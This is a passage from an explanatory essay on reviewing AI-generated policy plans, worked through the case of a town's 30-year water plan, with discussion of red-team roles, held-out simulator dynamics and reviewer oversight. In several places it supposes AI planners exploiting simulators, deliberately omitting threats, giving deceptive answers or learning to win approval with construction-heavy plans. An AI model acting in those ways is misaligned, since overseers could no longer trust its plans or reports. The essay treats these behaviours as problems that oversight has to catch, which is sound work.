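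Adding proposers helps less if they tend to miss the same threats. Suppose three systems each identify 80% of the threats that matter. If they miss threats independently, all three will miss only 0.2³, or 0.8%. If half of the threats each one misses are missed by all three because of a shared blind spot, together they will miss slightly more than 10%, and a fourth similar system will hardly help. A farmer or a retired pump operator might notice some of the threats in that blind spot.

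A rival planner that can invent any future could make any plan fail by adding a meteorite strike. People therefore have to judge whether each failure could really happen, and every plan, including doing nothing, has to be tested against the same futures. A meteorite strike that ruins all the plans equally gives no reason to prefer one.

Relationships are the hardest part to trust. Tests expose a bad lever, anyone can read a list of measures, and a rival can supply a missing threat. But a mistaken equation changes the result of every test, and few reviewers can read the code. As the section on simulators explained, a second author helps only if that author has separate evidence. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* adds that evaluators should hold back some of a simulated world's *dynamics*, the rules by which it changes, so they can check whether a system learned the task or learned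 to exploit the simulator. For the town, this would mean running the plan with aquifer and demand equations that the planner had never seen.

*Role Architectures* suggests giving AI systems *red-team* roles, in which they plan harmful behaviour as a hypothetical challenge. The council could check its own defences by asking such a system for a deliberately bad plan that passes every test. If the system succeeds, the council has found a flaw in the simulator or the measures before a real planner could exploit it.

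### How well language models frame a problem

The best direct evidence on AI help with framing comes from two studies by the same team. The earlier one, *LLM-assisted initial problem conceptualization in decision-making under deep uncertainty* (Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues, 2025), used ChatGPT-5 to turn plain-language descriptions of the lake problem and an electricity market into working programs. ChatGPT-5 succeeded after a few rounds of human checking and correction, and other common language models did slightly worse.

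The section on simulators described the coding errors in a 2026 study. The same study also shows which parts of a problem a language model finds by itself. The table groups the components on the researchers' list by type and gives the average number of each type that ChatGPT 5.2 Instant found at first from the short description of the electricity market.

| Type of component | XLRM part | On the list | Found at first |
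|---|---|---|---|
| The wind producer's bid (quantity and price) | L | 2 | 2 |
| The rule that sets the market price | R | 1 | 1 |
| Quantities that vary by chance, such as demand | X | 6 | 5 |
| Deep uncertainties about how rivals price their bids | X | 8 | 0 |
| The producer's expected revenue | M | 1 | 0 |
| Constants and one other formula | R | 11 | 0 |

The language model found all the levers but none of the listed deep uncertainties and no correct measure, which fits the division of work suggested above. The comparison is a little harsh, because the short account did not mention how rivals set prices. It did mention expected revenue, so the measure probably counted as missing because the formula left out the penalty for undelivered power. The comparison also covers only one small, invented problem.

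The researchers checked the language model's output for consistency with a full description they had written beforehand, and in one run this led them to remove something useful. The model had added the possibility that some of the market's constants would shift over the long term, and they told it to take this out because the description didn't include it. That was right for their experiment, but a company deciding whether to build a wind farm that will run for decades would want to know what happens if average demand changes. A reviewer who deletes whatever the client didn't mention will lose the suggestions that only an outsider would make.

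Pei and colleagues also suggest that language models can spot viewpoints that people overlook. Their test didn't show this, because the researchers named both viewpoints and the model only filled in the details. They warn that small changes in a prompt can lead to very different answers. A council could make use of this sensitivity by putting the same question to several models in several wordings and discussing the points on which the answers differ.

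Faster framing may leave less room for discussion. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that these methods can repair broken conversations between experts, decision makers and the public, because people work out the solutions together. If a language model fills in the table in an afternoon, the farmers and the finance ministry may never have the argument that filling it in used to require. Pei and colleagues hope instead that people will spend less time transcribing and more time judging. The outcome depends on how the council uses the time it saves.

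### Scenario scrutiny

Some plans have no simulator, especially those that depend on how governments and companies react. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes a test that needs only writing. Anyone proposing a policy writes a plausible story in which it makes the world better, and keeps asking what happens next.

The AI Futures Project wanted to write a story in which the United States and China agreed to pause AI development before either had built a superhuman programmer. The writers then realised that neither country could check whether the other was keeping the agreement, because much of the technology for checking did not exist. They added an emergency programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, which also changed what they thought governments should do now.

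Writers should also ask at each point whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every party has already done whatever best serves its interests. A story in which a country signs an agreement and never looks for a way out is probably wishful thinking. One reader objected that governments often act from pride or whim. The group thinks a writer may assume this but should state the reason.

Scenario scrutiny looks for one believable future in which a plan works, while RDM looks for the futures in which it fails. The AI Futures Project treats scenario scrutiny as a minimum requirement for a plan. It warns that writers may become attached to one story, or overconfident in it because they wrote it in detail. A language model can also write a fluent success story for almost any plan, so a story from an AI planner is weak evidence that its plan will work, and someone else should write the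 next step.

*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, would reintroduce simulation. It calls for an exploratory model of AI policy that think tanks could run across tens of thousands of futures. The futures might differ in whether China blockades Taiwan, whether the chip factories there survive, and whether the Dutch government restricts exports of chip-making machines. The author knew of nobody doing this.

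The proposal describes two risks that would also apply to councils. If several organisations adapt the same base model, their plans will tend to fail together wherever the model is wrong. If the model is public, AI companies could use it to predict what the think tanks will do and act first. The author thinks the first risk is worth taking and that it is too early to worry about the second.

### Reviewing a 30-year water plan

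Suppose the town asks an AI planner for a 30-year water plan. The council requires that no year have more than 20 days of shortage and that the total cost stay under $120 million. The planner proposes to repair leaks, build half a recycling plant now and the other half when demand reaches a trigger level, and buy water from the upstream city in dry years. It reports that the plan meets both requirements in 96% of 1,000 futures. The council's hydrologist then runs the plan in 1,000 held-out futures, and it meets both requirements in 71% of them.

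The reviewers first check whether chance could explain the gap. With 1,000 random futures, a pass rate of 71% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, which is too small to explain the gap.

Next, the reviewers check whether the plan does worse on the held-out futures because the planner tuned it to its own test futures or because the held-out futures are different. They draw 1,000 new futures from the planner's generator, and the plan passes in 93% of them. Tuning therefore explains about 3 points of the 25-point gap in pass rates, and the other 22 come from conditions that are more common in the held-out set.

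They search the 290 held-out failures for those conditions. One box contains the futures with a drought longer than seven years and imported water at more than twice today's price. The plan fails in 216 of the 240 futures in the box, a density of 90%, and these make up 74% of all the held-out failures, which is the box's coverage. Only 20 of the 1,000 new futures from the planner's generator fall inside the box, because the generator reshuffled the town's records since 1960, which contain no dry spell longer than six years. The hydrologist had used a 500-year reconstruction from tree rings that includes four droughts longer than seven years, so the council can't dismiss the box as unrealistic.

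The reviewers also run the held-out futures through the regional water agency's older simulator. The plan passes in 69% of them, so the weakness isn't specific to the first simulator.

A 71% pass rate could still be the best available, so they ask how other plans do in the same futures. The town's engineers have proposed building the whole recycling plant at once.

| Plan | All 1,000 held-out futures | The 240 in the drought box | The other 760 |
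|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 38% | 0% | 50% |
| AI planner's plan | 71% | 10% | 90% |
| Engineers' plan | 74% | 40% | 85% |

The engineers' plan passes more often than the AI planner's only because 24% of the held-out futures are in the box. If that share were below about 14%, the AI planner's plan would pass more often. The council doesn't know the chance of a long drought with expensive imports, but it can discuss whether that chance is nearer to 5% or 30%.

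Before choosing, the reviewers describe the box to the planner, without showing it the futures, and ask it to fix the plan. The planner adds a contract under which the city must sell the town a fixed amount of water in droughts at a fixed price. The hydrologist tests the revised plan on a new sealed set of futures, because the description of the box gave the planner information about the old set. The revised plan passes in 88% of the new futures.

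A councillor now asks what the city will do in the fifth year of a drought. The contract's penalty for not delivering is $500 per acre-foot, but the water would be worth about $1,500 per acre-foot to the city's own residents, so the city would keep the water and pay the penalty. The simulator had treated delivery as certain, so none of the thousands of runs included this possibility. When the reviewers let deliveries vary from none to all of the promised amount, the pass rate falls to 76%.

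The council approves the leak repairs and the first half of the plant, which are useful under either plan. It sends the contract back and asks for a penalty above $1,500 or a store of water that the town controls.

### The case for

The hardest judgement the review left to the council was whether the chance of one kind of drought was above or below 14%, and no one had to forecast rainfall in 2050. This is why comparing plans is often easier than forecasting. An error in the simulator may also leave the order of the plans unchanged if it affects them all alike, but not if it favours one of them, as certain deliveries from the city did.

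The failures were also concrete enough that a lawyer could check the penalty clause and a geologist could check the tree rings without knowing anything about AI. The reviewers never had to decide whether the planner had left out long droughts by mistake or on purpose, because the same tests expose both.

Cheaper modelling could bring this kind of review to towns that could not have afforded the Colorado analysis. In the RAND commentary *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?*, Hollywood (2025) expects AI to supply better drafts for policy workshops and to revise them during the discussion. In the longer term, he thinks it could let far more of the public take part in planning.

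One reader of Drexler's essay argued that the arrangement also rewards honesty. Each planner is one of 10 or 20 systems answering the same question, and a deceptive answer that disagrees with the others leaves a record. People stop using a system they catch lying. This gives a planner a reason to be honest only if the others don't make the same false claim and somebody reads the record.

### The case against

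The tests miss whatever the simulator and the measures leave out, and a powerful planner makes this problem worse. Suppose nobody measures the health of the wetlands below the reservoir. An engineer who knows the place might protect them anyway, but a search that scores only shortage and cost will choose plans that drain them whenever that saves money. The harder it searches, the more of these plans it will find. Reviewers can add a measure for wetlands once somebody notices the problem, but nobody can list everything that matters.

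Some plans will be too novel for any simulator. If an AI system proposed covering the reservoir with an engineered film of algae to stop evaporation, nobody would have data on how the film behaves in a storm or how it affects fish. The reviewers could vary their guesses, but they would have no evidence that the true behaviour fell within the range they tried. The method therefore works best for plans that recombine familiar projects and worst for new inventions, which might be the main reason to ask an AI system. Drexler's small steps help when people can try an idea on a pond first, but some plans can't be tested at a small scale.

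The reviewers may also come to depend on AI at every step. In the town's review, AI systems could have written the simulator's code, listed the threats, described the failures and repaired the plan. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI weakens the skills that oversight needs. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in. People tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and are more likely to agree with a decision they see before forming their own. Their position paper takes its evidence from studies of automation, chatbots and coding agents, so we can only guess how fast a water council would lose its judgement.

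*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, notes that people cannot realistically check every step of a plan with a hundred actions. It lists three ways around this: certifying only the main subgoals, flagging unusual steps for review, and using other AI models to screen the plan first. The survey calls the question of who checks the screening models unresolved.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding deliberate points of friction, rotating reviewers before they tire, and having them practice to maintain their expertise. Before showing reviewers any results, a council could ask them to write down where they expect a plan to fail. It could also have them do one review a year without AI. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends judging oversight by what people detect, how well they intervene and how long it takes. To measure detection, the council could include 20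 plans with known flaws among those under review. If the reviewers caught 12, it would know that they were missing two in five.

A system may behave badly even when each of its parts behaves well. A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* points out that decent people can make up a misaligned corporation, and that organisations with many members can defend their goals as stubbornly as any single agent. Another reader expects strong pressure towards larger budgets within such a system. In the town, every planner might learn that councils fund plans that include construction, and every critic might learn that harsh reviews bring no further work. No test of a single plan would reveal either habit, so someone has to review the plans the whole system has approved over several years.

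The same reader doubted that open agencies would be fast or cheap enough to compete with single agents. A 30-year water plan can wait six months for a review, but a company whose competitors let one system plan and act within the hour is under more pressure to be fast, and may drop its human reviewers first.
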